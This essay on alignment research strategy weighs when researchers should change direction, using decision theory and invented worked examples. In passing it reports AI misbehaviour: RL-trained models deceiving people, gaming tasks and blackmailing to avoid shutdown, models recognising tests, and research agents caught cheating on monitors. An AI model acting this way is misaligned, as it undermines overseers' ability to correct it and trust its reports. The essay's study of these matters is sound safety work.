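# Should AI alignment researchers change direction when their approach would fail in plausible worlds?

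## What the question asks

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act as their developers intend, including systems more capable than the people who supervise them. Most of the difficulty comes from supervising these more capable systems. *Core views on AI safety* (2023), a strategy statement from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, compares the problem to judging chess moves. A grandmaster easily spots a novice's bad moves, but a novice struggles to spot a grandmaster's. People overseeing a system well beyond human experts would be in the novice's position, and if its goals conflicted with theirs, they might not find out in time.

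Most of what alignment researchers know comes from an easier version of this problem. In *Alignment is not solved*, Jan Leike (2026) described the work at Anthropic as still "on easy mode" because people could read and understand what models produced at the time. Nobody knows how similar the easy version is to the hard one.

A *research direction* is a line of work that someone pursues over months or years because they expect it to help make advanced AI safe. Its *theory of change* is the chain of steps that should lead from the research to a better outcome. For example, a researcher might design tests that provoke bad behaviour in language models. Her theory of change is that the tests will reveal faults, developers will train the faults away, and the corrected model will keep behaving well once it is more capable and nobody can check its work. If one of those steps fails, the tests may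 still be good science, but they no longer serve the purpose she chose them for. The question is what she should do when she learns that a step would fail in a future she cannot rule out.

### Bets on facts not yet known

Among other things, an alignment researcher has to guess how fast AI abilities will grow. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) judge that progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow or plateau, continue at its recent pace, or accelerate dramatically. A programme that needs fifteen years of theory makes sense only in some of those cases.

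*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, lists the background assumptions behind their plan and what each implies. They think powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030, so they favour safeguards that engineers can quickly add to present training methods over approaches with stronger theoretical guarantees that may not be ready in time. They also assume rough continuity, meaning that general abilities will not leap ahead when inputs such as computing power and research effort rise gradually. This lets them test as they go instead of designing for arbitrarily capable systems. They concede that if a single step led from chatbots to a system that made all human economic work obsolete, they would very likely have missed some major problem. Their approach would probably fail in that world, but they judge it unlikely on the evidence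 and have kept to their plan.

Another unknown is whether faults will show up in testing. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish test settings from real use more often, so dangerous abilities could escape notice before release. Evan Hubinger (2025), who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, writes in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that the misaligned behaviour found up to then was easy to catch because the models wrote out their bad reasoning in full and staged scenarios could draw it out. He expects later models to hide it better. More encouragingly, Leike reports that his colleagues found and removed a dataset that made Claude Opus 4.5 much more prone to recognise tests, and that the finished model both recognised tests less often and misbehaved less. He guesses that test recognition explains only a small part of the improvement he saw during 2025.

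Another uncertainty is whether methods that work on today's models will also work on stronger ones. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine*, a reply to Hubinger, gives the example of Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot, who built a steam-powered vehicle in 1769. He could learn from seventy years of steam pumps, but no pump had ever needed brakes. He built the vehicle without them and allegedly drove it into a wall. Leike expects an easier transition, because the steps from present models to an AI that can do alignment research look small and continuous to him, and developers could adjust their safeguards at each one.

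### How far apart the worlds lie

In 2023 Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, drew a scale of how hard alignment might be. It runs from trivial, through building the steam engine, carrying out the Apollo programme and solving P versus NP (a famous unsolved problem in computer science), to impossible.

*Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (Sammy Martin, 2023) makes the scale of difficulty more exact by asking which technique would be enough at each level. At level 1, models do the commonsense thing with no special effort. At levels 2 and 3, developers need to train them on human ratings of their answers, or to add ratings from other AI models. From level 4 on, good behaviour under human inspection no longer shows that a system has the intended goal, and overseers need AI help. By level 6 they also need tools that examine the system's internal workings. Systems at level 7 routinely defeat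 those tools, though researchers can still contain and study them. Level 8 assumes a "sharp left turn", Nate Soares's name for what happens when an AI's abilities spread rapidly and its alignment doesn't keep up, so the necessary theory has to exist beforehand. At level 9 developers must give up deep learning, the technique behind today's leading models, and at level 10 nothing works. Martin placed the methods then in use between levels 2 and 3. Refining training on human ratings therefore addresses nearly the whole technical problem at level 2 but very little of it at level 8.

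Informed people disagree about how hard alignment is. Hubinger thinks that if developers only have to train away faults they can easily detect, the problem is no harder than developing the steam engine, and they can manage it. He also thinks nobody has gathered much evidence against the problem being as hard as the Apollo program, and he is somewhat sceptical that it is as hard as P versus NP. According to the reply with the Cugnot story, even a problem only as hard as the steam engine could kill everyone, because developers might need a few rounds of tinkering with a superintelligent system and not get them.

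Readers who commented on the reply disagreed about what Olah's line measures. One took it to be total effort of any kind, roughly the number of person-hours. Another took "steam engine" to mean precisely that developers need not get everything right on the first try. Because of this confusion, a *world* here means one way things might turn out, described by the facts that determine whether an approach works, which is narrower than a point on the line. For a researcher whose method is to find and repair faults, whether there will be a second try matters much more than the number of person-hours.

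The right work depends on how hard AI safety is, which differs across plausible worlds. Anthropic described three scenarios in 2023. If existing techniques are largely sufficient, the company might turn to helping policymakers with AI's wider disruption. If safety is hard but achievable, its task is to find safe ways to train powerful systems and spread those methods. If safety is essentially unsolvable, its task is to prove that and raise the alarm so that governments and others can prevent the development of dangerous systems. The worst scenario may look like the best one until very powerful systems exist.

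A *plausible world* is one probable enough that ignoring it could change which direction seems best. The threshold depends on the alternatives and on how much is at stake in that world.

### Two kinds of evidence

To *reconsider* is to compare one's research direction with the alternatives again, and one may decide to stay. To *pivot* is to leave that direction for another. Anthropic promises to reconsider when it describes its plans as "short-term bets that we are prepared to alter as we learn more". How much a researcher must learn before she should pivot is a separate question, and the answer depends partly on what kind of thing she has learned.

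Let W be a world that threatens a researcher's approach. *Evidence of failure* raises P(failure | W), the probability that the approach fails if W holds. *Evidence for the world* raises P(W), the probability that W holds. The probability that W holds and the approach fails is the product of the two. She can get either kind of evidence without the other. For example, a designer of behavioural tests might conclude, just by thinking about it, that her tests would be useless on a model that recognised every one of them. She would have learned nothing about whether such models are coming. If she then reads that models increasingly tell tests from real use, W becomes more probable, but her view of how the tests would fare in W doesn't change.

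In practice, too, one of these judgements can change without the other. Early in 2025 Leike was nervous enough about heavy reinforcement learning (training by reward for results) to write an internal memo about it. Models trained that way were deceiving people and gaming their tasks, and most of them would blackmail people to avoid being shut down. Simple additions to the training data then reduced blackmail to essentially zero in Anthropic's tests, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards. That made one bad world less probable, but it didn't change Leike's other judgement, that many current approaches will stop working in the same way once people cannot understand what models do.

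Hubinger has estimated the probability of such worlds. At the start of 2024 he gave a 5–10% chance that scaling up pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, would by itself produce catastrophic misalignment. By late 2025 he had lowered this to 1–5%, because much larger models had remained predictors. He had given 20–25% to a different danger, that long reinforcement learning on real-world tasks would select for power-seeking agents, and he still regards it as the most worrying. Hardly anyone had yet trained models that way, so he learned little from the lack of trouble.

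Some experiments provide evidence almost entirely about whether a method fails. For example, researchers test their methods on "model organisms", which are models they have deliberately made misaligned. If an oversight method misses a planted fault, its designers have learned something fairly solid about how it performs when such faults exist, but much less about how often they arise unplanted. For that they need cases from ordinary training. Hubinger reports some in which models that had learned to cheat on their tasks became badly misaligned more generally. *How difficult is AI alignment*, a follow-up to Martin's scale, gives concrete examples of what people should expect to observe at different levels, which prepares them to recognise evidence for a particular world.

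### Questions that are easily confused with this one

A proof that a method cannot work would apply in every world, so there would be no worlds to weigh against each other. A proof of a narrower limit might not settle the question. Suppose someone showed that a method cannot work on arbitrarily intelligent systems. Leike could accept this without changing direction, because he thinks researchers only need to align an AI that is as good as people at alignment research, and can then let it take over. Whether the limit matters depends on whether his plan works, so the researcher still has to consider in which worlds it would.

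One failed experiment is also not evidence of failure in the sense used here. Leike says that for much of 2025 his team's research on overseeing models focused on "hard fuzzy tasks", where no clear standard separates good work from bad, and made little progress. The team does not really know why. Its best guess is that the fuzzy tasks for which it has labelled answers do not benefit from reasoning, in which case the trouble may lie in the choice of tasks. A disappointing year like that should lower confidence in the research direction somewhat, but it does not identify any fact about future AI that the direction depends on.

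A researcher may also be badly suited to the work. That can be an excellent reason to leave, but it doesn't depend on whether the approach would fail in plausible worlds.

### Three test cases

A researcher may have conclusive evidence that her method fails in a world she judges to be 1% likely, and only in that world. Such a case is realistic, since the low end of Hubinger's estimate for misalignment from pre-training alone is 1%. Taking that world into account will not change which direction is best unless a rival direction does almost as well in the other 99%, or far more is at stake in the 1%. If neither is true, the world is not plausible by the definition above, and she need not reopen the question until something raises its probability.

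Suppose a designer of behavioural tests thinks there is a 40% chance that models behave well whenever they recognise a test, and believes that otherwise her tests would catch serious faults. At 40%, she almost certainly needs to compare her work with the alternatives again. She may well continue with it if no alternative looks better across both possibilities. Her choice also depends a lot on what "fails" means. Martin argues that a technique too weak for the world it is used in can do harm, because it makes systems look aligned and more useful while the real fault stays hidden. Tests that find nothing only waste effort unless they persuade a company to release a dangerous model, in which case they are worse than no tests.

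In the last case, the method works in every world, but others would develop it anyway. Training on human ratings may be close to a method that others would develop anyway because, as Martin notes, it also makes a model more useful and easier to sell. The researcher has no evidence that her method would fail, but she may have a stronger reason to leave than in either of the other cases. She lacks *counterfactual impact*, the difference between what happens if she does the work and what happens if she doesn't. Having the method a year earlier could be worth something, but if her colleagues would finish it just as soon without her, she contributes almost nothing.

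Olah's advice, as Martin reports it, fits this last case well. Olah recommends promoting any method that reduces the risk in some scenarios and that no one would otherwise work on, even if the method fails in many other scenarios. Martin asks whether this standard is too lenient, given the harm a weak technique can do in a hard world.

The first claim to examine in light of these cases is that a researcher should reconsider her approach when she learns that it would fail in a plausible world. This nearly follows from the definition of a plausible world, although reconsidering takes time, and she may not know whether a world is plausible until she has done some of the comparing. The second claim is that she should change direction. To justify that, she would need a new direction that is better by enough to make up for the skill, time, standing and funding she would lose by moving.

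## How far evidence of failure lowers a direction's value

To judge whether another direction is better by enough to justify a move, a researcher has to score both on the same scale. A natural scale is how much the work raises the chance that advanced AI turns out well. The value of a direction is then

V = Σ P(W) × [P(good outcome | W, work done) − P(good outcome | W, work not done)]

The sign Σ means she works out the product for every world W and adds up the results. P(W) is again her probability that W holds. The worlds must not overlap and must cover every possibility, so that their probabilities add up to 100%. The brackets contain the chance of a good outcome in W if she does the work, minus the chance if she doesn't and everyone else carries on. This difference is her counterfactual impact in W. It is zero if her method fails there or others would have supplied it just as soon, and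 negative if the work does harm.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A researcher sorts possible futures into easy, middle and hard worlds and compares her current direction, A, with an alternative, B. The table shows how many percentage points each direction would add to the chance of a good outcome.

| | Easy worlds | Middle worlds | Hard worlds | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
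| Probability | 30% | 40% | 30% | |
| A adds | 0.1 | 2 | 0 | 0.83 |
| B adds | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.65 |

A scores 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 2 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.83 points. These gains are far larger than one person could achieve, but her choice depends only on the ratio between the two scores.

Suppose she now reads a convincing argument that A is useless in hard worlds. Her score for A stays at 0.83, because she had already given it zero points in those worlds. If she had given it 1 point there, its score would have been 1.13, and the argument would have cut it by more than a quarter, to 0.83. A would still be ahead. How much the argument lowers A's score therefore depends on how much value she had expected from A in hard worlds.

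If A turns out to be useless in some world, its score falls only by what that world contributed. Complete failure in the easy worlds would lower A's score by 0.03 points, less than 4% of its value. The score can fall further if A does harm. For example, if A created false confidence in hard worlds and lowered the chance of a good outcome there by 1 point, its score would drop to 0.53, below B's.

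Now suppose she learns that A does nothing in half of the middle worlds, the worlds she was working for. A's average gain across the middle worlds falls from 2 points to 1, which lowers its total to 0.43. B is now well ahead at 0.65.

She could also change her mind about how likely each world is without learning anything new about either method. If her probabilities move to 25% easy, 25% middle and 50% hard, A scores 0.525 and B scores 0.875. A is as good in each world as before, but she now thinks the worlds it suits are less likely.

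### The cost of switching

A higher score for B does not yet justify a move, because moving has a cost. She can express it as the share c of B's value that she would lose. She should then move if

(1 − c) × V(B) > V(A)

With A at 0.43 and B at 0.65, B is the better choice unless c is more than about 34%. After the probabilities change, A is at 0.525 and B at 0.875, and B is better unless c is more than 40%.

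If the main cost is retraining, c depends on how long she has left. Someone with ten useful years ahead of her can spend almost three and a half of them on retraining before the move stops paying. If she thinks her work only matters until powerful AI arrives, and expects that in four years, she can spend about sixteen months. A short horizon therefore favours staying put, even though nothing about her present direction has improved. (It may also change the scores themselves, if B needs a decade to produce anything.)

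### When it pays to look

The researcher also has to decide whether to look for new facts, beyond those she comes across. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) sets out the proof and describes earlier work that anticipated it, including an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Hosiasson.

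Let u(j, W) be the value of taking option j in world W, and let E stand for the possible results of a study. If the researcher chooses now, she picks the single best option and expects

max_j Σ_W P(W) × u(j, W)

If she waits for the result, she can pick the best option for each result separately, and expects

Σ_E max_j Σ_W P(W) × P(E | W) × u(j, W)

The second amount cannot be smaller than the first, because she can always pick the same option whatever the study finds, and then the two amounts are equal. Skyrms writes in *The Value of Knowledge* that the informed decision is strictly better if there is any chance that the information will affect it.

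In the invented example, suppose a study would point to a hard world 70% of the time if the world is hard and 30% of the time if it isn't. She starts again from the original table, so the study has a 42% chance of pointing to a hard world. If it does, the probability of a hard world rises to 50%, and she switches to B because it has an expected 0.89 points against 0.59 for A. Otherwise the probability falls to about 16%, and she stays with A because it has an expected 1.00 points against 0.47 for B. Averaged over both results, she expects 0.96 points, compared with 0.83 if she stays with A regardless.

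Reconsidering one's direction is often closer to thinking over what one already partly knows than to running a study. Good thought his theorem covered this too. According to Torsell, Good treated a person's existing evidence as a kind of record and consulting it as an observation like any other, which his proof justified "provided that the cost is negligible". Skyrms extends the result to pure reflection, where the thinker learns no outside facts. This requires only that she trust the process, meaning that if she supposes she will be 20% confident of something after thinking it over, she must be 20% confident of it now on that supposition.

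The time a study takes is rarely negligible for a working researcher. If the value of her work is proportional to the time she puts in, the 70/30 study is worth at most about 13% of her remaining working time. If moving to B would also lose her a fifth of B's value, the limit drops to about 6%. A weaker study, which gave the right answer 60% of the time, would only slightly favour B when it pointed to hard worlds. If moving would lose her more than about 5% of B's value, she would stay on A whatever that study found, so it would be worth nothing to her. Large losses from switching therefore weaken the case for reconsidering as well as the case for moving.

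This is also why reconsidering is easiest to justify early on. EA Forum's *Value of information* points out that information is usually worth more to people whose beliefs would shift easily under new evidence, because it is more likely to change what they do. A researcher who picked her direction after one conversation will probably gain more from a week of comparing alternatives than someone who compared them carefully last year.

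Good also assumed that gathering evidence does not change the facts. Skyrms shows how this can fail with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it before it is needed to check that it is. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* has a case closer to research. Someone choosing between a crime novel and a biography can find out who the villain is before she decides, but knowing would spoil the novel. Similarly, a researcher who needs conviction to do good work might lose it by comparing A with B every month. The comparisons would then harm her work even if they took no time.

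The proof also assumes that the researcher knows she will respond sensibly to what she finds. Skyrms describes a compulsive loser who draws the right conclusion from an experiment and then picks the worst option. A researcher who knows that she tends to quit after reading any well-written criticism has some reason to limit how much of it she reads. A researcher who would explain away every criticism gains nothing from reading it, but she can hardly use that to justify not reading it.

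### Results that cannot count against the work

People who explain away all evidence against their view make a mistake that probability theory describes exactly. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* opens with Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and described their accusers' reasoning in 1631. The accusers took an evil life as proof that a woman was guilty, but they also took a good life as proof, because witches try to appear virtuous.

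For any hypothesis H and possible observation E,

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

Her present probability is the average of the probabilities she might end up with, weighted by how likely each one is. So if one result would raise it, the other has to lower it. In the 70/30 study, her probability of hard worlds has a 42% chance of rising to 50% and a 58% chance of falling to about 16%, which averages to the 30% she started with.

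Suppose a researcher is developing a method for catching faults that colleagues have planted in a model. She takes each catch as a sign that the method will work on future systems, and each miss as a sign that the planted fault was unrealistic. If misses never lower her confidence, then catches give her no reason to raise it, and she learns nothing about future systems from her experiments.

The rule also fixes how large the changes must be. Say she is 60% confident in the method and thinks a catch is 90% likely. If a catch would raise her confidence to 64%, a miss must lower it to 24%. Researchers who mostly run experiments they expect to succeed should therefore gain a little confidence from each success and lose a lot from a failure.

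She might object that a miss makes the work more valuable by showing how much the method still needs. That can be true, since a direction's value is different from the probability that its method already works. But that value is also an average over possibilities, so by the same rule, if a miss is a reason to do more of this work, a catch is a reason to do less.

An experiment doesn't need a possible result that would make her leave. A miss may lower A's score from 0.83 to 0.75, and if that is still above B's score, she is right to stay. But she would be wrong to raise the score after a catch and keep it at 0.83 after a miss.

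A researcher may also put off examining a criticism because she suspects it is right. If she expects a careful reading to lower her estimate of her direction's value, that estimate is already higher than her own beliefs support, and she should lower it before she reads.

### Waiting for a better moment

Even if B is worth more than A after switching costs, it may be better to wait before switching. Economists have studied this choice for firms. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, notes that with most investments, a firm can delay to learn more but cannot recover most of its money once it invests. Investing now therefore gives up the chance to decide later with better information. Economists call the value of that chance option value.

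The value of waiting before changing direction can be large. In *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, McDonald and Siegel (1986) modelled a project whose benefits and costs both fluctuate unpredictably. They found that, under reasonable assumptions, a firm should wait to invest until the benefits are twice the costs. They applied the same analysis to scrapping a project. Changing research direction resembles both decisions, because the researcher invests in a new direction and scraps much of what she built up in the old one. However, the factor of two comes from a model of firms with well-diversified investors, so it can't be assumed to hold for a research career.

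Suppose the researcher in the invented example has learned that A does nothing in half of the middle worlds. She has ten working years left, and moving to B would take two and a half of them. A scores 0.43. B scores 0.65 before counting the time lost to moving and about 0.49 after, so moving looks better in a simple comparison. But suppose she will also find out in one year whether she is in an easy, middle or hard world. She can stay on A until then and move only if the world is hard. This plan scores about 0.72, far more than the 0.49 for moving permanently now.

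Waiting is better here only because she cannot undo the move. If she could return to A without losing anything, she could start retraining now and go back if the world turned out to be easy or middle, which would also score about 0.72. Researchers who stay partly involved in their old direction therefore have less reason to delay.

Waiting also makes sense only if she expects to learn something. In the example, waiting beats moving now only if the answer arrives within about six years, or sooner if the answer is less reliable. If she cannot name anything she expects to learn, she is staying on A, which has a value of 0.43. The facts that would settle the matter may also come too late to use.

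### Work that machines may do anyway

In all of these calculations, the researcher changed her mind about her method or about the worlds. A direction can also lose value because someone else would do the work, which makes the "work not done" term larger. The most important case may soon be work that AI would do.

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported an experiment from Anthropic's fellows programme in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, which they later gave the more modest title *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). They chose ten faults with public benchmarks, such as sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief), deception under pressure and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each one, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train the fault out of a small open model. Each agent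 searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The agents could read each other's results.

A method's score on each benchmark was the fraction of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. Chen and colleagues combined the scores from three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, which is zero if any one of them shows no improvement. They rejected methods that significantly reduced general ability, did not let agents copy a stronger model's behaviour, and hid one benchmark for each fault from the agents.

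For all ten faults, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In a separate audit using Petri, a tool that puts models through simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, these methods reduced the fault in almost every case. Anthropic reports that they closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault.

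For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to devise a method. They submitted 30 ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and the people received $150 an hour.

Chen and colleagues say they do not treat this as a direct comparison. The people submitted an idea once and could not improve it after seeing a score, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Picking the highest of many noisy scores also overstates how good the winning method is. The participants may not represent the strongest alignment researchers, since people at leading companies may have more time, resources and incentive. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on average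 across runs, while first attempts by six researchers closed 20% on average. When Anthropic instead compares the best method with the best human proposal, the agents' lead is 20%.

The experiment is still a reason for people who refine fixes for known, measurable faults to recalculate their direction's value. In the invented example, suppose that in every world automated systems would soon supply part of what A contributes but none of what B contributes. Once that part reaches about 22%, A's score falls below B's. The researcher has learned nothing bad about A, but her own work on it adds less as automated systems get better at A.

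How much a researcher should subtract from a direction's value depends on whether and when the automated work would happen. Running the agents is cheap and Anthropic has released the software, so many groups could do it. If she plans the next five years assuming that only people can do this kind of work, she is probably making a mistake.

Human ideas also mattered more to the result than the contest suggests. Chen and colleagues gave 30 runs a human idea to start from and let the agents in another 30 choose their own direction, and the human ideas made no difference. But the agents in both groups had read the same literature, most of which people presumably wrote. On sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods built on a single published technique. When the team removed the literature review from the sycophancy runs, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%, though this is weak evidence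 because there was only one run of each kind. The brackets in the value formula cover the contribution of one more idea, which was small here even though past human research contributed a lot.

The agents needed a benchmark to work towards. Chen and colleagues propose that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find. Human work keeps more of its counterfactual impact, at least for now, on the faults they list as too new or too rare for anyone to have measured, and on those that may appear only when a system works on its own for days. The same is true of the problems they set aside because people cannot easily tell good research from bad, so an automated researcher's errors could pass unnoticed. It is also true of work on supervising the agents, since monitors caught them cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and Chen and colleagues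 think these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

Automation therefore seems likely to first lower the value of work for easier worlds, where developers can see and measure the faults. But the range of work that machines can do may expand. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* described agents that outperformed human researchers on the open problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. A researcher who moves to B because machines can do A may have to repeat the calculation in a year or two.

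### If the probabilities are guesses

The obvious objection is that nobody has measured the probability of a hard world or how many points a direction adds in one, so a researcher could pick figures to justify whatever she already wanted to do.

She can check how much depends on the figures by leaving the probabilities open. Let e, m and h be the probabilities of easy, middle and hard worlds. In the original table, A beats B if

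h < m + e/15

Easy worlds hardly affect the comparison between A and B. A is better whenever middle worlds are at least as probable as hard ones, and B is better whenever hard worlds have a probability above 50%. Two people who put the probability of hard worlds at 10% and 30% can both prefer A, provided each thinks middle worlds are at least as likely as hard ones.

Once she has learned that A does nothing in half of the middle worlds, B is ahead if

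h > m/3 + e/15

This holds whenever hard worlds have a probability above 25%, however the researcher divides the remaining probability among other worlds. If moving to B would reduce B's value by a fifth, the threshold rises to a third. A researcher who is sure only that the probability of hard worlds is between 35% and 70% can therefore decide without a more precise estimate.

The gains are harder to defend than the probabilities. A was originally ahead only because it added 2 points in middle worlds. If it had added 1.5, B would have been ahead, and no one can estimate gains that precisely. An honest researcher would have called the original comparison a tie and stayed on A because switching takes time and effort. Small leads in a calculation like this mean very little. No figures are needed if B does at least as well as A in every world and better in one that might hold. B then has the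 higher value under any probabilities, and only the time and effort of switching can justify staying on A.

Some philosophers think that a person in this position should use ranges of probabilities rather than single ones. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that Good's theorem does not carry over to people with such imprecise beliefs, given the plausible decision theories for them, because evidence can make a range wider. Suppose someone is 50% confident that a fair coin landed heads, and has no idea how probable some unrelated claim is. She then learns that the coin landed heads exactly if the claim is true. Her probability for heads now covers the same huge range as her probability for the claim. If she had to bet on the coin and disliked wide ranges, she might have preferred not to learn this. The published version (2016) favours theories that permit people to avoid free evidence over theories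 that oblige them to. This weakens a researcher's duty to seek evidence that her approach would fail, but does not give her a general reason to avoid it.

Disagreement about which worlds belong on the list is a more serious problem. The finding that A fails in hard worlds changed nothing only because the researcher had already listed those worlds and given A a value of zero in them. If she had never thought of them, the same finding would have forced her to redo the table. Much of the dispute about failures in plausible worlds probably arises because the critic thinks he is pointing out a new world, while the researcher thinks she took it into account years ago.

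Suppose the critic adds a world to the original table, gives it a probability of 10%, and claims that A does nothing there. He also has to say what B does there. If B does nothing either, both scores shrink by a tenth and A keeps the same relative lead, so the two sides can agree on how to rank A and B without settling whether the world is real. A third direction that did help there could overtake both. For B to take the lead, it would have to add more than about 1.6 points in the new world, which is more than it adds anywhere else in the table. To argue for B over A, the critic therefore has to show that B would help that much in the new world, as well as that A would fail there.

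## Whether to work for the most dangerous worlds

One reason to choose a direction that helps in hard worlds is that people are most likely to die there. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, made this argument in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022). *Iterative design* is the ordinary engineering routine of trying a design, seeing what goes wrong, fixing it and trying again. His argument has three steps:

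1. Where iterative design works for alignment, people probably survive, because they can see the problems and fix them.
2. Most of the danger therefore lies in worlds where iterative design fails.
3. Research meant to reduce the danger should therefore aim mostly at those worlds.

The argument can hold even if iterative design will probably work. Suppose, with invented figures, that iterative design has an 80% chance of working, and that the chance of AI killing everyone is 5% if iterative design works and 80% if it fails. The total risk is then 20%, and four-fifths of it comes from the less likely case, where iterative design fails. Wentworth is far more pessimistic. When readers questioned the essay, he put the probability that iterative design fails to align advanced AI close to 1.

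### How iteration breaks down

Most of Wentworth's readers already knew of two ways iteration can fail. In a fast takeoff, AI abilities jump so suddenly that developers must get the design right beforehand. With deception, a system behaves well to mislead its developers, so they can't find the fault by watching it. Wentworth takes both seriously but spends most of the essay on simpler failures.

His example of hidden problems is a software company. An executive worried about errors in the company's product pays developers a bonus for changes that reduce the error messages on his dashboard, and docks their pay for changes that increase them. Developers can earn the bonus by fixing bugs or by making the program stop reporting them, and the software starts to fail silently. At first the dashboard looks better and customers notice no difference, but over time the product gets worse because the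 hidden errors don't get fixed. This can happen without any developer intending it, since the bonus rewards hiding an error as much as fixing it.

Wentworth thinks training on human ratings has the same flaw. People rate what a model does, and training makes highly rated behaviour more common. This fixes some faults, but it also favours any fault that raters systematically overlook, even if the model is too weak to deceive anyone. One objection is that companies routinely reward people for hiding problems, and humanity is still here. He answers that the public often learns of such problems only after a disaster, and that with twentieth-century technology it was hard for any disaster to kill everyone.

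Developers may also not know what to look for. Wentworth imagines asking an AI to design a cheap fusion generator that he can build in his garage. It works as promised and he shares the plans, but he never asked whether someone could turn it into a bomb. Testing the generator would not have prompted him to ask. His historical example is leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly but did harm that took decades to become apparent. An AI adviser could suggest the missing questions, but people who need that help often know too little to check the answers.

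Some goals are also very hard to measure. Wentworth borrows an example from Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher. Someone who wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try different messages and see which ones work. There is no such test for helping Bob work out whether he should vote for Alice, and someone who tries to learn how by trial and error may only learn to persuade him.

### A method that needs visible faults

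The argument is uncomfortable for someone who designs behavioural tests, because it implies that her counterfactual impact would be close to zero in both kinds of world. If models hide their faults from her, she has nothing to report. If the faults are easy to see, Wentworth thinks developers will fix them anyway, because customers complain, engineers file bugs and companies hire testers. He said this about research on human ratings, but it applies equally to her tests.

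An alignment researcher can still help if ordinary use misses some faults that a careful search would find. Wentworth thinks worlds that depend on this extra effort are too rare to matter. He expects ordinary commercial work to correct either enough faults or so few that a little more work from researchers would almost never change the outcome. Critics replied that iterative design can work more or less well, and that research can improve it. If survival requires it to reach some threshold, the worlds near that threshold may be the best ones to work for, even if they make up only 5% of the total.

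Wentworth has a general reason to doubt this. The problems that remain after everyone has done the usual work are the ones it handles badly, so a different kind of work will generally achieve more. This seems sound as a rule of thumb, but it assumes that companies will do enough of the usual work before they run out of time.

Experience in 2025 doesn't settle the dispute. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike reports that Anthropic's models improved greatly between May and November on an automated audit, in which one model is used to try to elicit misbehavior from another and a third is used to judge the result. OpenAI's and Google's models improved around the same time, and GPT-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5. Because all three companies' models improved together, no single researcher's contribution looks decisive, which fits Wentworth's view. But alignment researchers were responsible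 for at least some of the improvement. Leike credits his colleague Jon Kutasov with most of the work on the training data that nearly eliminated blackmail.

Wentworth would also expect audit results to improve if training had only hidden the faults. Leike's finding that test recognition played only a small part is some evidence against this, but auditors can miss a fault even when the model doesn't know it is being tested.

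### Survival is not assured where iteration works

Iterative design may eventually find a solution, but developers may run out of time first. As one reader of Wentworth's essay pointed out, companies in a race might get several tries and still need more, and the problem changes as models become more capable.

People may also not try hard enough to make AI safe. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, an article from early 2026, reports two such views. Stuart Russell, a professor of AI, thinks safe AI is possible but that companies won't build it without regulation, because they would have to make their systems millions of times safer to match the risk people accept from nuclear reactors. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the research group Redwood Research, has written that political will for international coordination and heavy investment in safety could reduce the existential risk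 from misalignment to 7%. He thinks the risk depends strongly on how hard people try. If so, researchers who work for worlds where iteration is possible may help people survive in them.

Adrià Garriga-Alonso came to the opposite conclusion. He quit his AI safety job in December 2025 because he saw no point in doing more speculative alignment work. He thinks developers can fail many times and recover, because new models need a lot of capital, improve fairly slowly during training and have so far progressed smoothly from one to the next. He agrees with Wentworth that people will probably be fine if they can learn from failures, but unlike Wentworth, he thinks they can.

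Transformer also reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research makes no further progress. Such a drop lowers the stakes of all alignment work, but it does not refute Wentworth. His argument depends on how the danger is divided between worlds, and the remaining risk could lie almost entirely in worlds where iterative design fails.

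### Danger that research can reduce

A more serious problem is that Wentworth draws a conclusion about where work would reduce the danger from premises that are only about where the danger is. One reader asked whether researchers can make progress in the worlds where iteration fails. Technical fields usually advance by iteration, so researchers who can't iterate should expect to achieve less.

In the invented example, worlds where iterative design works contribute 4 percentage points of risk and the other worlds contribute 16. Suppose a year's work could remove one hundredth of the risk in the worlds where iteration works, or 0.04 points. A year's work on the other worlds would have to remove at least one four-hundredth of their risk to do as well. If it would remove less than that, the researcher should work on the worlds where iteration works, even though they contain only a fifth of the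 total risk.

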